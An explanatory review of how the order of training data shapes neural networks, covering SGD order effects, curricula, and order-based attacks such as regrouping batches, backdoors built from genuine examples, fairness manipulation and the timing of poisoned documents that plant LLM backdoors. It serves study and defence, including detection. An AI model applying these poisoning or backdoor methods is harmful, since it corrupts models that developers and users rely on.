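Each batch of training data moves a network's parameters, and the next batch's gradient depends on where the parameters are when it arrives. The same batch therefore produces a different correction in second place than it would in first place. Suppose that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from parameters θ with a learning rate of η, and that batches A and B have gradients g_A and g_B at that point. Training on A moves the parameters to θ − η g_A. At this new point, the gradient of B is approximately

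g_B − η H_B g_A

Here H_B is the curvature of the network's error on B, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. In a network with many parameters it is a large table of numbers, the Hessian matrix. Subtracting η times the new gradient gives the result of training on A and then B:

θ − η (g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

In the opposite order the last term is η² H_A g_B, and the rest is the same. So the difference between the two results is approximately

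(A then B) − (B then A) = η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that, for small learning rates and smooth enough errors, this approximation is off by at most a constant times η³. The expression in the last parentheses is a Lie bracket. The online post *the training example lie bracket* computes it for pairs of examples in a working network and reports that it tended to be larger for features that the loss function modeled badly.

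For example, a network might have a single parameter x, with an error of (x − 1)²/2 on batch A, which is smallest at x = 1, and (x + 1)²/2 on batch B, which is smallest at x = −1. The gradients are x − 1 and x + 1, and both curvatures are 1. Training starts at x = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. If A comes first, its gradient is −1, so x moves to 0.5. The gradient of B is then 1.5, so x moves to −0.25. If B comes first, x moves to −0.5 and then to 0.25. In both cases, x ends closer to the minimum of the batch that came last. The formula gives 0.25 × (−1 − 1) = −0.5, which is exactly the difference between −0.25 and 0.25 because the curvature is the same everywhere.

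With these errors, SGD is the fixed-fraction learner described earlier, because each batch moves x halfway toward that batch's best value. The order effect shrinks quickly as the steps get smaller. Cutting the learning rate tenfold, to 0.05, gives results of −0.0025 and +0.0025, a difference a hundred times smaller. If neither error had any curvature, each error's gradient would be the same everywhere and order would make no difference.

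The formula can also predict which order is better for a third dataset. Sweeney multiplies the Lie bracket by the gradient of the error on that dataset, and the sign of the result predicts which order will leave less error. In tests on language models, this picked the better order of two datasets at least 98 percent of the time when each dataset supplied one correction, and 72 to 73 percent of the time when each supplied 20. In a separate set of 1,020 trials, accuracy fell from 81.5 percent at 20 corrections to 65.3 percent at 50 corrections, while guessing would give 50 percent. The formula describes learning near the starting point, and long training moves the network away from it. In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, Chen (2026) tried a similar score on blocks of at least 162 corrections, and the score's predictions tended to be backwards.

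### From two batches to a whole epoch

For an epoch of many batches, the same calculation gives

final parameters ≈ θ − η × (sum of all gradients) + η² × (sum, over every pair of batches, of the later one's curvature times the earlier one's gradient)

The first sum is the same for every ordering. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) derives more generally that all orderings give the same result to first order in the learning rate and begin to differ at second order. Swapping a pair of batches replaces one term of the second sum with another. Random reshuffling makes each batch in a pair equally likely to come first, so on average the order favors neither.

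Suppose an epoch in the one-parameter example has two batches like A and two like B. The final value of x ranges from −0.56 for the order A, A, B, B to +0.56 for the order B, B, A, A. The six possible orders average exactly 0, where the combined error is smallest, but none of them ends there. Random order leaves every epoch a little off target, but the direction varies. If each epoch pushed the parameters one unit away from the average in a random direction, 100 epochs would typically leave them about 10 units away. A fixed order that pushed in the same direction every time could move them 100 units.

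The push doesn't always accumulate like this. Repeating A and then B forever takes x to −1/3 and no further, because each batch moves x more the farther x is from that batch's best value. With a lower learning rate of 0.05, x settles at −0.026. But a real network's error can have many separate low points, and a consistent push early in training may send the parameters toward one they would not otherwise have reached.

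Most networks also train with more elaborate optimizers than plain SGD. AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps a running average of recent gradients and moves the parameters along that average, so each batch affects the updates for several steps. Batches near the end of training have had less time to contribute, though they catch up if training continues. In *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026), Sweeney calculates that over a window of 16 corrections the weight of a gradient falls from 0.815 in first position to 0.100 in last. The running average also makes lowering the learning rate less effective at reducing order effects. Halving the rate cuts the order effect to about a quarter under plain SGD, but only to about half under AdamW.

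Order effects are large enough to mislead a researcher who compares two similar training sets. Sweeney trained a one-billion-parameter language model on a 50/50 mixture of math and code, and again on a 70/30 mixture, using 25 random orders of each. The average differences in error between the mixtures were tiny, below 0.002. Comparing just one order of each would have contradicted the average result about 17 percent of the time at the lowest of three learning rates and 44 percent at the highest.

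### Two fixed orders that taught a network to add

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) provides striking evidence that order affects what a network learns. The task was addition modulo 9,973, which works like adding hours on a clock with 9,973 hours. There are about 100 million possible pairs of numbers. LeDoux trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on 300,000 of them, about 0.3 percent, and tested it on a million others. Four runs used the same pairs, starting parameters and settings, and differed only in the order of the examples. Each run stopped after 5,000 passes through the training pairs, or earlier if the network got 99.5 percent of the test pairs right.

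| Order of the examples | Accuracy on new pairs | Epochs of training | Share of gradient attributed to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, same every epoch | 99.5% | 487 | 83% |
| One random order, same every epoch | 99.5% | 659 | 84% |
| New random order every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 | 87% |
| Sorted by the correct answer, same every epoch | 0.01% | 5,000 | 89% |

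The reshuffled network memorized all its training pairs but could hardly answer new ones. The network that received the examples sorted by answer did no better than guessing, even on its training pairs. Each of its batches contained only eight or nine neighboring answers, and the next batch contained different ones, so successive corrections worked against each other.

LeDoux also found traces of the order inside the first network. Networks that learn this kind of addition tend to represent each number by a set of waves that repeat a whole number of times between 0 and 9,972. In the run sorted by remainders, the strongest wave after only three epochs repeated 101 times, or about once every 99 numbers. The same wave was strongest with all six seeds LeDoux tried, although each seed also selected different training pairs. This regularity can only have come from the sequence, because no single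 example shows that the data was sorted in steps of 99. The network trained in one fixed random order used other waves.

The last column of the table shows how much of the gradient LeDoux attributed to order. At intervals, LeDoux saved the state of the network and recorded the average gradient over the next epoch, then ran three more epochs from the same state in new random orders and averaged their gradients. The part of the original gradient in the same direction as this average counted as content, and the remainder counted as order. LeDoux's headline figure is that order accounts for about 85 percent. But the share was just as high in the reshuffled run, where the network learned almost nothing from order, and highest in the run that failed completely, so it doesn't measure how much of a network's learning comes from order. LeDoux makes a similar point, and warns that the order component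 includes noise as well as anything useful. The figure does show that the gradient over a single epoch is a poor guide to the average over many orders.

Several things limit how far the accuracy figures generalize. LeDoux repeated only the two successful orders with other seeds. All six runs with a fixed random order succeeded within 700 epochs, as did five of the six sorted by remainder, while the sixth stalled at 20 to 25 percent accuracy. The task is also unusually favorable to fixed orders, because in clock arithmetic almost any fixed sequence contains regular patterns that a network can use to build a solution. LeDoux concedes that this may not hold in other domains. Finally, networks that memorize such sums often learn the general rule much later, a delay called grokking, so the reshuffled network might have succeeded with more time.

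The advantage also shrank when data were plentiful. With a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs in the training set, networks trained on reshuffled data learned the task too. Over five seeds, networks took an average of 230 epochs with a fixed random order and 253 with reshuffling. The gap widened when LeDoux weakened weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters and discourages memorization. Networks then took 1,206 epochs with a fixed order and 1,776 with reshuffling. Order seems to decide whether a network learns the task only when the examples provide too little to learn from.

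The experiment also doesn't separate the sequence of the batches from the grouping of examples into batches, both of which a fixed order keeps constant. LeDoux treats them as one and leaves the distinction to later work. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication, although the code and data are public.

### What pretraining and the learning rate change

Chen calls LeDoux's experiment the sharpest counterexample to a very different result. Chen further trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters already trained on a large body of text, on math problems. Each problem appeared under two conventions that call for different answers. Chen used ten orders of this material, ranging from switching conventions at every correction to finishing the first convention before starting the second.

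In the standard version of the experiment, the learning rate fell gradually to almost zero. Under nine of the ten orders, between 41 and 49 percent of the model's correct answers followed the second convention. The tenth order, which finished one convention before starting the other, raised the figure to 87 percent. So the model strongly favored what it had learned last, but only when the two conventions were taught completely separately. When Chen kept the learning rate constant instead, the spread among eight of the mixed orders grew from 4 percentage points to 22.

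In the one-parameter example, repeatedly training on A and then B leaves x at −1/3 with a learning rate of 0.5 but at −0.026 with a rate of 0.05. A trainer who finishes with small steps therefore removes most of the effect of the last few batches. Small final steps can't help much if the entire second half of training uses one convention, because the model has not recently trained on the other.

Order affected which convention the model used much more than it affected the model's ability to solve the problems. Across twelve arrangements, the combined accuracy under the two conventions stayed constant to within about 10 percent, while the share following the second convention ranged from 4 to 87 percent. Under a test that accepted only one convention, this would have looked like a large change in ability. The effect of order almost disappeared when Chen marked each prompt with the convention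 to use, because the model could then learn both instead of having to settle on one.

Chen concludes that order has a lot of influence on an untrained network and little on one whose parameters already encode a great deal. This is plausible, but besides pretraining, the two experiments also differ in task, size and how far the learning rate fell. LeDoux planned a gradual decline over 5,000 epochs, so the rate was still above 95 percent of its peak when the two successful runs stopped. Chen also cautions that the experiment could not have detected small differences among the nine orders that looked alike.

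### Curricula

Trainers have long tried to help networks learn by using a curriculum, which presents training material in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. As LeDoux recounts, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues showed in 2009 that this can speed up training and improve performance on new data. But in 2021, Xiaoxia Wu and colleagues ran thousands of ordering experiments and found only marginal benefits when the data were clean and training continued until the network stopped improving.

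Wu and colleagues attributed most of the benefit of curricula to the changing size of the training set. Many curricula begin with a small set of easy examples and add harder ones later, so the network sees the easy examples more often. A manipulator who controls only the order of the data couldn't do this, because it requires repeating some items. LeDoux objects that these experiments shuffled the examples within each stage, so they could not have revealed the effect of a fixed sequence.

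Researchers have returned to this question with language models, because pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) often passes through the data only about once. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained more than 200 models on up to 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Sorting the text by measures of difficulty, such as how well it compresses, helped in the early and middle stages of training. Using sorted text as a warm-up before ordinary training produced lasting gains of up to 3.5 percent.

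Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of order from the effect of selection. In three of their settings, performance on the sorted data peaked early and then declined as the hardest text arrived. They then trained again on only the data used up to the peak, in shuffled order. This worked better than training on all the data in random order, so leaving out the hardest text helped by itself. The sorted version did better still, which points to an effect of order. The comparison may slightly favor the sorted version, because the data were cut off where that version performed best.

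Saving the best training data for last is less effective when the learning rate falls during training. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, sorted text from low to high quality. This order beat shuffling by a wide margin when the learning rate stayed constant, but the advantage shrank when the rate fell as usual, because the best text arrived just as the steps became small. They propose lowering the rate less and averaging the last few saved copies of the model. With these changes, models with 1.5 billion parameters scored 1.64 percent higher on standard tests than with random shuffling, a gain that comes from the order and the new training procedure together.

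Other developers have adopted the remedy. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small language model whose developers sorted the data within each source, kept the proportions of the sources unchanged, and averaged six copies of the model saved late in training. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) tested a larger share of carefully chosen data in the last tenth of training. This gave the best score when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then dropped, but slightly lowered the score when the learning rate declined gradually. Because the test changed the mixture of data as well as its timing, it doesn't isolate the effect of order.

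The best position for important data may be partway through training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measures a finished model's error on its own training data, in the order in which the data arrived. The error is lowest on the stretch of data that the model has retained best, which can lie just before a sharp drop in the learning rate. Ten training runs each placed the same high-quality code in a different tenth of the training sequence. The model did best on new code when the high-quality code fell in the stretch with the lowest error. These runs come close to isolating the effect of order, and they show that the last data reliably has the most influence only while the model's updates remain large.

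Reported gains are largest when data are scarce. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) sorted examples by their estimated influence on the model. Its best results beat random order by 12.42 percentage points for RoBERTa models and 4.62 for Llama models. LeDoux similarly found that order matters more when there is less to learn from the examples.

The effect of order may also depend on the model's size. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared a random order with three curricula in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The models went through the same broad phases of learning in every order. The curricula made training more stable in the smaller models, but the differences narrowed in the larger ones. Sorting by difficulty also changed when the models saw each kind of source, because some sources contain harder text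 than others. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the differences came from the order of difficulty or the order of sources.

### Traces of training order inside a model

The order of training data can affect a model's internal workings even when it makes little difference to the model's answers. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) gave 16,000 famous people meaningless new names and divided them into six groups. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on questions and answers about each group in turn. They then asked the model about the names and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer. When they averaged each group's activations and plotted the averages along a suitable direction, the six points lay on a straight line in the order of training.

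The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a flat boundary to separate two sets of activations. It distinguished names in the first group from names in the last with more than 90 percent accuracy, including names that were not in the probe's training data. Groups next to each other in the sequence were harder to tell apart, particularly early ones. After some extra training, a model that had learned two groups in turn could itself identify which group a name came from with about 80 percent accuracy.

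The signal mainly reflects how recently a name appeared in training. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues retrained the model on an earlier group, that group moved to the recent end of the line. But recency can't explain all of it. After 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed together, which made every group equally recent, the probe still distinguished the first group from the last with about 63 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing. Differences in activation size or in the model's confidence did not explain the result either. In a check where the groups were mixed from the start, the probe's accuracy fell to 50 percent.

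The trace is much weaker for individual examples. When every name appeared in both stages but with different questions, the probe correctly identified a question's stage only about 60 percent of the time, and further mixed training erased even that trace. The experiments used models of at most eight billion parameters and taught them separate blocks of artificial facts, which is far from ordinary shuffled training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not claim that models use this information when they answer questions, but they suggest that a model might someday use it to tell recently implanted beliefs from older ones.

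## Can an attacker harm a neural network by reordering its training data?

An attacker can ruin the training of a small image classifier by reordering the examples, without altering any of them. Shumailov and colleagues showed this in 2021 using an attacker positioned between the stored data and the network. When training software asks for the next batch, the request passes through several components, including the program that draws the random order, the code that fetches data in advance, the operating system and the disk. In large projects, different organizations may run these components. Whoever controls one of them can hold data back and release it in another order.

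In the basic version of the attack, the attacker knows nothing about the network or the data beforehand and sees only the passing batches. During the first epoch, the attacker delivers the batches unchanged, keeps copies, and uses them to train a substitute network, called a surrogate. After that, the attacker uses the surrogate's loss on an example (a measure of its error) to estimate how large the real network's error on that example is. The attacker ranks the data by loss, delivers it in a harmful pattern, and keeps training the surrogate alongside the real network.

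The surrogate can be much weaker than its target. In one experiment, the target was ResNet-18, a fairly deep image classifier, and the surrogate was LeNet-5, a far smaller network that cannot reach the same accuracy. The most damaging attack still worked as well through a surrogate as it did with direct access to the target's losses. In principle, the attacker could look for the sequence that best exploits the order-dependent term described in the previous section, but this takes too much computation. Ranking examples by loss takes little computation and can substitute for that search because examples with large errors usually have large gradients too.

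Shumailov and colleagues tried four patterns. One sorts the data from lowest loss to highest, and another sorts it from highest to lowest. The other two alternate between the low-loss and high-loss halves of the ranking. With eight items numbered from lowest to highest loss, one of these starts at the ends and moves inward (1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5), and the other starts in the middle and moves outward (4, 5, 3, 6, 2, 7, 1, 8).

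### Reordering batches and regrouping examples

The attacker can apply these patterns to whole batches or to individual examples. Reordering whole batches leaves the contents of each batch as random as before. Rearranging individual examples creates new batches, and one may contain only easy examples while another contains only hard ones. Shumailov and colleagues call this "batch reshuffling", but "regrouping" is a clearer name, because trainers reshuffle at random and the attacker arranges the examples deliberately. Both attacks use every example once per epoch, so an attacker who controls only the order of the data could carry out either.

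The table shows how accurately the trained networks classified new examples. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and AGNews is a collection of news articles on four topics. Each range spans the results for the four patterns.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reordered batches | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
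| Regrouped examples | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

The CIFAR-10 figures for regrouping understate the damage because Shumailov and colleagues report each network's accuracy at its best epoch, which in these runs was the first, before the attack had begun. In later epochs, accuracy was close to the 10 percent that guessing would give. The attacks did less damage to the news classifier. Reordering its batches made almost no difference, and regrouping lowered its accuracy by between less than 2 and 34 percentage points, depending on the pattern.

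The one-parameter network from the previous section shows why regrouping does more harm. Suppose each of four batches contains one example that pulls x toward 1 and one that pulls it toward −1. The two pulls cancel at x = 0, so a network that starts there stays there, and reordering the batches changes nothing. If an attacker regroups the eight examples into two batches that pull toward 1, followed by two that pull toward −1, the epoch becomes the A, A, B, B sequence from that section, which takes x to −0.56. Random batches of a reasonable size resemble one another, so an attacker who can only reorder them has few differences to exploit, while one who can regroup the examples can create larger differences.

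The extended results of Shumailov and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 network's loss of 11 or 12 points under batch reordering came mostly from repeating the same fixed batches, rather than from their order. In the runs in the table, the attacker reused the data collected during the first epoch. In other runs, which sampled the data afresh for every epoch, reordering batches had almost no effect on CIFAR-10, while regrouping was still harmful. These were single runs, so they can't establish small differences. Repetition could do harm if, for example, the trainer's software normally crops or flips the photographs at random in each epoch, because replaying stored copies would remove that variety.

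The networks with reordered batches classified more than 99 percent of their training photographs correctly, compared with 95.5 percent for the unattacked network, but did worse on new photographs. This fits the explanation that they saw less varied data.

The attacker may not need to control all of training. Shumailov and colleagues found that a single epoch of training on data in a harmful order can slow learning or even wipe out all earlier progress. Even if training later recovers, a company that rents computers by the hour has to pay for the extra time.

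### A backdoor made from genuine examples

Attackers usually create a backdoor by tampering with training examples. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a red pixel above every tank in a set of photographs, so that the trained network mistakes other objects under a red pixel for tanks. They showed that an attacker can achieve something similar using only genuine, correctly labeled photographs.

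The method works because SGD averages the gradients of all the examples in a batch, so very different batches can produce the same correction. Suppose a network has two parameters and a tampered batch would have the gradient (3, −1). Two genuine examples with gradients (4, 0) and (2, −2) average to (3, −1), so training on them changes the network exactly as the tampered batch would. In a real network with millions of parameters, the attacker can only find an approximate match. Shumailov and colleagues drew random combinations of genuine examples and looked for those whose gradient came closest to the target. A larger dataset helps the attacker because it offers more combinations.

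They tested this on VGG16, another image classifier, using CIFAR-10. When they tampered with the photographs in the ordinary way, the trigger worked 99 percent of the time. With genuine photographs, it worked 91 percent of the time (give or take 13 points) when they had access to the network, and up to 68 percent (give or take 19 points) when they didn't.

This striking result isn't an order effect, because the attacker chooses which examples the network sees, repeating some and leaving others out. An attacker who could only change the order could group the chosen examples into a few batches, but would also have to deliver all the others during the same epoch. To a first approximation, the corrections in an epoch add up to the same total in every order, so the remaining examples would tend to undo the effect. Such an attacker's best chance would be to put the chosen batches at the very end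 of training.

### Shifting errors onto one group of people

A trainer would more easily notice an attack that makes a photograph classifier do no better than guessing than one that moves errors from one group of people to another while overall accuracy stays about the same. On Light Blue Touchpaper, a computer security blog, Shumailov's team imagined a company that wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring system. The company collects financial data that fairly represent the whole population, so an auditor who checked the dataset would find nothing wrong. To bias the system, the company starts training with ten rich men and ten poor women.

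This was an illustration, not an experiment. The evidence suggests that the company's approach would work better if it saved its biased selection for the end. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to predict from US survey data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured fairness by the gap between men and women in how often the network correctly predicted a high income and how often it wrongly predicted one. This gap changed a lot from one epoch to the next, even after overall accuracy had settled.

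The order of the data caused most of this variation. Ganesh and colleagues trained 50 networks that started with different parameters but received the data in the same order. Their fairness scores rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. When another 50 networks started with identical parameters but received the data in different orders, the correlation was 0.04. Women with high incomes were the smallest group in the data, and over the later epochs the networks changed their predictions for almost twice as large a share of them as of any other group.

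A network's fairness depended much more on the most recent batches than on earlier ones. Ganesh and colleagues continued training 1,000 saved copies of networks with different training histories, using the same sequence of batches for all of them. Their fairness scores became similar before the end of one epoch. The copies all became fair or all became unfair, depending on whether the sequence came from an epoch that had produced an unusually fair network or an unfair one.

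They then designed orders to produce a chosen result. They built batches with a fixed proportion of high earners among the women until they ran out of suitable examples. They put these batches at the end of the epoch and the leftover examples at the beginning, in random order. The network saw every example in the original dataset once and no others, so this is strictly an order-only attack.

A single epoch of reordered data was enough to change how fair a trained network was. When the epoch ended with equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women, the network became about as fair as established methods for reducing bias would have made it. When it ended with one high earner for every three low earners, the network became less fair than one trained in the ordinary way, with little change in overall accuracy. More extreme proportions noticeably reduced overall accuracy, which would make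 the attack easier to spot.

Methods designed to reduce bias did not fully protect the networks. One such method gives more weight to examples from small groups, but the harmful order had a stronger effect than the added weight. Another adds a penalty for unequal error rates to the quantity minimized in training. This penalty grows as the network becomes less fair, so it limited the damage but did not prevent it.

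These networks had a single hidden layer of 64 units, tiny by current standards, and the attacker had to control the last epoch. Finishing training with a very low learning rate would probably weaken the attack, since small final steps reduced the influence of the last batches in Chen's experiments. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, also helped somewhat. With 30 percent of units switched off, the correlation between networks that shared an order fell from 0.94 to 0.80.

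### Disabling neurons with the first hundred examples

A more recent attack is meant to do lasting damage at the start of training. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), components that pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. If a unit's input is negative for every example, its output is always zero, and so is the gradient that would correct it. Engineers call such a unit "dead" because it may never recover.

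Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried to push units into this state by choosing which examples come first. Their attacker has full access to the network. For each position in the sequence, the attacker takes every unused example from a pool of 5,000, trains a temporary copy of the network on the sequence so far plus that example, and adds up the weights in one layer. The attacker then picks the example that gives the lowest total, because lower weights make negative inputs more likely. Choosing 100 examples this way requires training almost half a million temporary copies.

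The target was a simple network trained to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images. The table shows its accuracy on new images. The attacker chose only which examples came first, and the network then trained on all the others.

| Examples the attacker placed first | After one epoch | After five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.96% | 95.93% |
| 20 | 93.02% | 95.39% |
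| 50 | 92.73% | 95.67% |
| 75 | 91.95% | 95.27% |
| 100 | 92.06% | 95.04% |

Placing 100 examples lowered performance by 0.9 percentage points after five epochs. Even so few examples might have a lasting effect, but the evidence is weak. Li and colleagues ran each condition only once, and the results don't follow a steady pattern, since the network with 50 chosen examples did better after five epochs than the one with 20. Two ordinary random orders might also differ by several tenths of a point. All the networks kept learning, so the attack did not disable them.

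Li and colleagues did much more damage by adding examples. They created 200 artificial images, one for every 300 genuine ones, gave them all the same label, and mixed them into the training set. After five epochs, accuracy was 86 to 88 percent under most choices of label, a loss of 8 to 10 points, even though the trainer shuffled the enlarged dataset. Some networks recovered almost completely within the five epochs, so this attack isn't reliable either.

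### When poisoned examples arrive

The attacks so far target small classifiers, and nobody seems to have published a comparable order-only attack on a large language model. If a dataset already contains conflicting lessons, such as the two conventions in Chen's math experiment, an attacker might group them into separate blocks so that the model favors whichever comes last.

Whoever controls the order can also decide when the model sees any poisoned examples already in the dataset, which somebody has added or altered to do harm. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered those documents at random through the training data. In smaller experiments, they found that whether timing mattered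 depended on the model, the stage of training and the learning rate.

The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model learned a backdoor about equally quickly at three stages of pretraining. The backdoor made it switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches, and trained each on up to ten batches of poisoned text. With one low learning rate for all three copies, the backdoor worked well in each after four poisoned batches. With the model's original learning rates, the number was similar, though results for the earliest copy varied more.

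This experiment measured the backdoor immediately after the model had learned it, so it doesn't show which position would leave the strongest backdoor at the end of training. Later training on ordinary text weakens the backdoor, though in Pythia this happened slowly. But early poisoning has an advantage for the attacker. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which could reveal the backdoor. Further training on ordinary text soon corrected this mistake, while much of the backdoor remained.

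Timing mattered much more in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The dataset consisted of harmless questions, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples in which the model complied. Without changing the dataset's contents, they placed the poisoned examples and the refusals at the beginning, at the end, or throughout.

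| Learning rate | Poison at the beginning | Poison at the end | Poison spread throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Mostly ineffective | Effective with about 100 poisoned examples or more | Most effective |
| Falling steadily | Mostly ineffective | Ineffective | Most effective |

Poison at the beginning of training fails because the harmless examples that follow gradually remove the backdoor. Poison at the end fails under a falling learning rate because the steps have become too small for the model to learn much from it.

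Souly and colleagues also found that, with a constant learning rate and only 20 poisoned examples, the backdoor took hold when those examples came first but not when they came last. They have no good explanation for this, but suggest that fine-tuning on harmless questions somehow makes the backdoor harder to learn afterwards. In line with this, an attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples when fewer harmless ones came before it.

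In these fine-tuning experiments, an attacker who could insert poisoned examples would have gained little from also controlling their order. Spreading the poison evenly worked best, and ordinary random shuffling already does that. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues similarly found that when they packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model had to see more of them in total before the backdoor worked. They think that learning a backdoor may take a certain number of successive corrections, in which case putting many poisoned examples in one batch wastes some of them. So shuffling removes the attacker's control over order, but it doesn't protect against poisoned content.

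After pretraining, developers usually train a model in further stages, including one that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. When Souly and colleagues simulated a later stage by training the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. An attacker who cannot influence the later stages is therefore at a disadvantage. However, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when all the examples are harmless.

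### Couldn't the attacker simply change the data?

In a blog post, *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data*, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected that someone who can get into a system and change the order of the data should be able to change the data too. If so, attacks that use order alone have little practical importance, because a real attacker would choose a stronger attack.

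The objection is persuasive where the attacker can either add data or reorder it. In the MNIST experiments, adding 200 images usually did about ten times as much damage as choosing the first 100, and it didn't require any control over the order. Planting a backdoor in a large language model takes a few hundred documents, which an attacker might be able to publish on the web without breaking into anything.

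But some people can influence the order without being able to touch the data. A reader who replied to Gelman imagined a programmer who proposes a one-line change to the training code that sets the seed to a particular number, and says it will make training more reproducible. Fixed seeds do have this benefit, so a reviewer would probably approve the change, especially if it were one of many. The same reader mentioned attackers who share a cloud computer with the victim and interfere with its random number generator. Another difference is that altered data leave evidence, because anyone with the original files can compare them.

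However, an attacker who can only choose the seed has much less power than Shumailov's attacker. The seed selects one of many random-looking orders, and almost none of them sorts the examples by difficulty. The attacker has to try seeds one by one and keep the best. Someone who tries 1,000 seeds can expect to find an outcome that happens by chance about once in 1,000 runs. That may be enough to make a network somewhat less accurate or less fair, but it won't produce a working backdoor if only one order in many billions would do so. The reader suggested that a well-chosen seed could plant a backdoor or stop a network from learning, but none of the experiments described here did either by choosing a seed.

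Fairness is a more plausible target. Ganesh and colleagues' networks had similar fairness scores whenever they received the data in the same order, even if they started from different parameters. An attacker with a copy of the dataset and the training code could therefore try many seeds in private, find one whose last epoch leaves the network unfair to women, and propose that seed for the real run. The attacker would also need to know when training stops, because another epoch might reverse the effect. Nobody seems to have tested this attack from start to finish, and it might fail on larger networks.

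An attacker who controls the random number generator has more freedom, because they can make it produce orders that no seed would produce in an untampered generator. Statistical tests may not detect the tampering. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes an attack hidden in a random number generator that passed the tests suggested by the US standards agency NIST. However, that attack targeted a method for making models robust, not the order of training data.

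Another reader of Gelman's blog doubted that reordering would go unnoticed. Trainers commonly monitor accuracy from batch to batch, and they could also compare simple statistics, such as the average brightness of the images. LeDoux is more pessimistic, arguing that statistics within each batch look the same whether the order is structured or random, so the effect appears only in how successive corrections relate to one another. This can't be true of every harmful order, because a simple count of the answers in each batch would reveal the sorted order that prevented learning in LeDoux's own experiment.

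How easily a trainer could detect an attack therefore depends on what the attacker rearranges. Regrouping by difficulty does the most damage, but it produces batches that are unusually easy or hard. A trainer who watched only accuracy on the training data might miss the attack, because the regrouped CIFAR-100 networks scored at least 96 percent on their training photographs but no more than 31 percent on new ones. A trainer could detect the orders that Ganesh and colleagues designed by counting the high-earning women in the final batches. None of these checks would detect an attacker who reordered whole batches or chose a convenient seed, because each batch would still be an ordinary random sample.

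## Do language models judge the same evidence differently when it is reordered?

Many language models judge the same evidence differently when it is reordered, although the size and even the direction of the effect vary from task to task. Language models are the easiest of the three learners to test, because an experimenter can give the same model the same passages in several orders and compare its answers, scores or probabilities.

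Swapping two passages once isn't always enough to isolate the effect of order, because the model may favor one of them for another reason. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, pairs of short, contradictory documents. For example, an official guideline might recommend a working method called Agile, while a recent team update recommends Waterfall. The model's answer could depend on the order, on the label, or on a general preference for one of the two words. Fitch separated these influences by running four versions of each test. The table shows the calculation with invented figures. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so zero means a probability of 50 percent.

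| First document | Second document | Log-odds of answering "Waterfall" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall | 1.1 | 75% |
| Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile | 1.5 | 82% |
| Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile | −0.1 | 48% |
| Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall | −0.5 | 38% |

The log-odds of "Waterfall" average 0.7 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so coming first adds 0.4 and multiplies the odds by about 1.5. They average 1.3 when it is the update and −0.3 when it is the guideline, so the "update" label multiplies the odds by about 5. The average of all four rows, 0.5, reflects the model's bias toward the word itself.

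Fitch tested 13 real word pairs with ten wordings of the documents and found a primacy effect every time. Its size depended heavily on the wording. Moving an answer from second place to first multiplied its odds by 1.4 in one version and by 5.9 in another, although the documents disagreed in the same way in both. When Fitch set labels against order, the labels had about four times as much influence.

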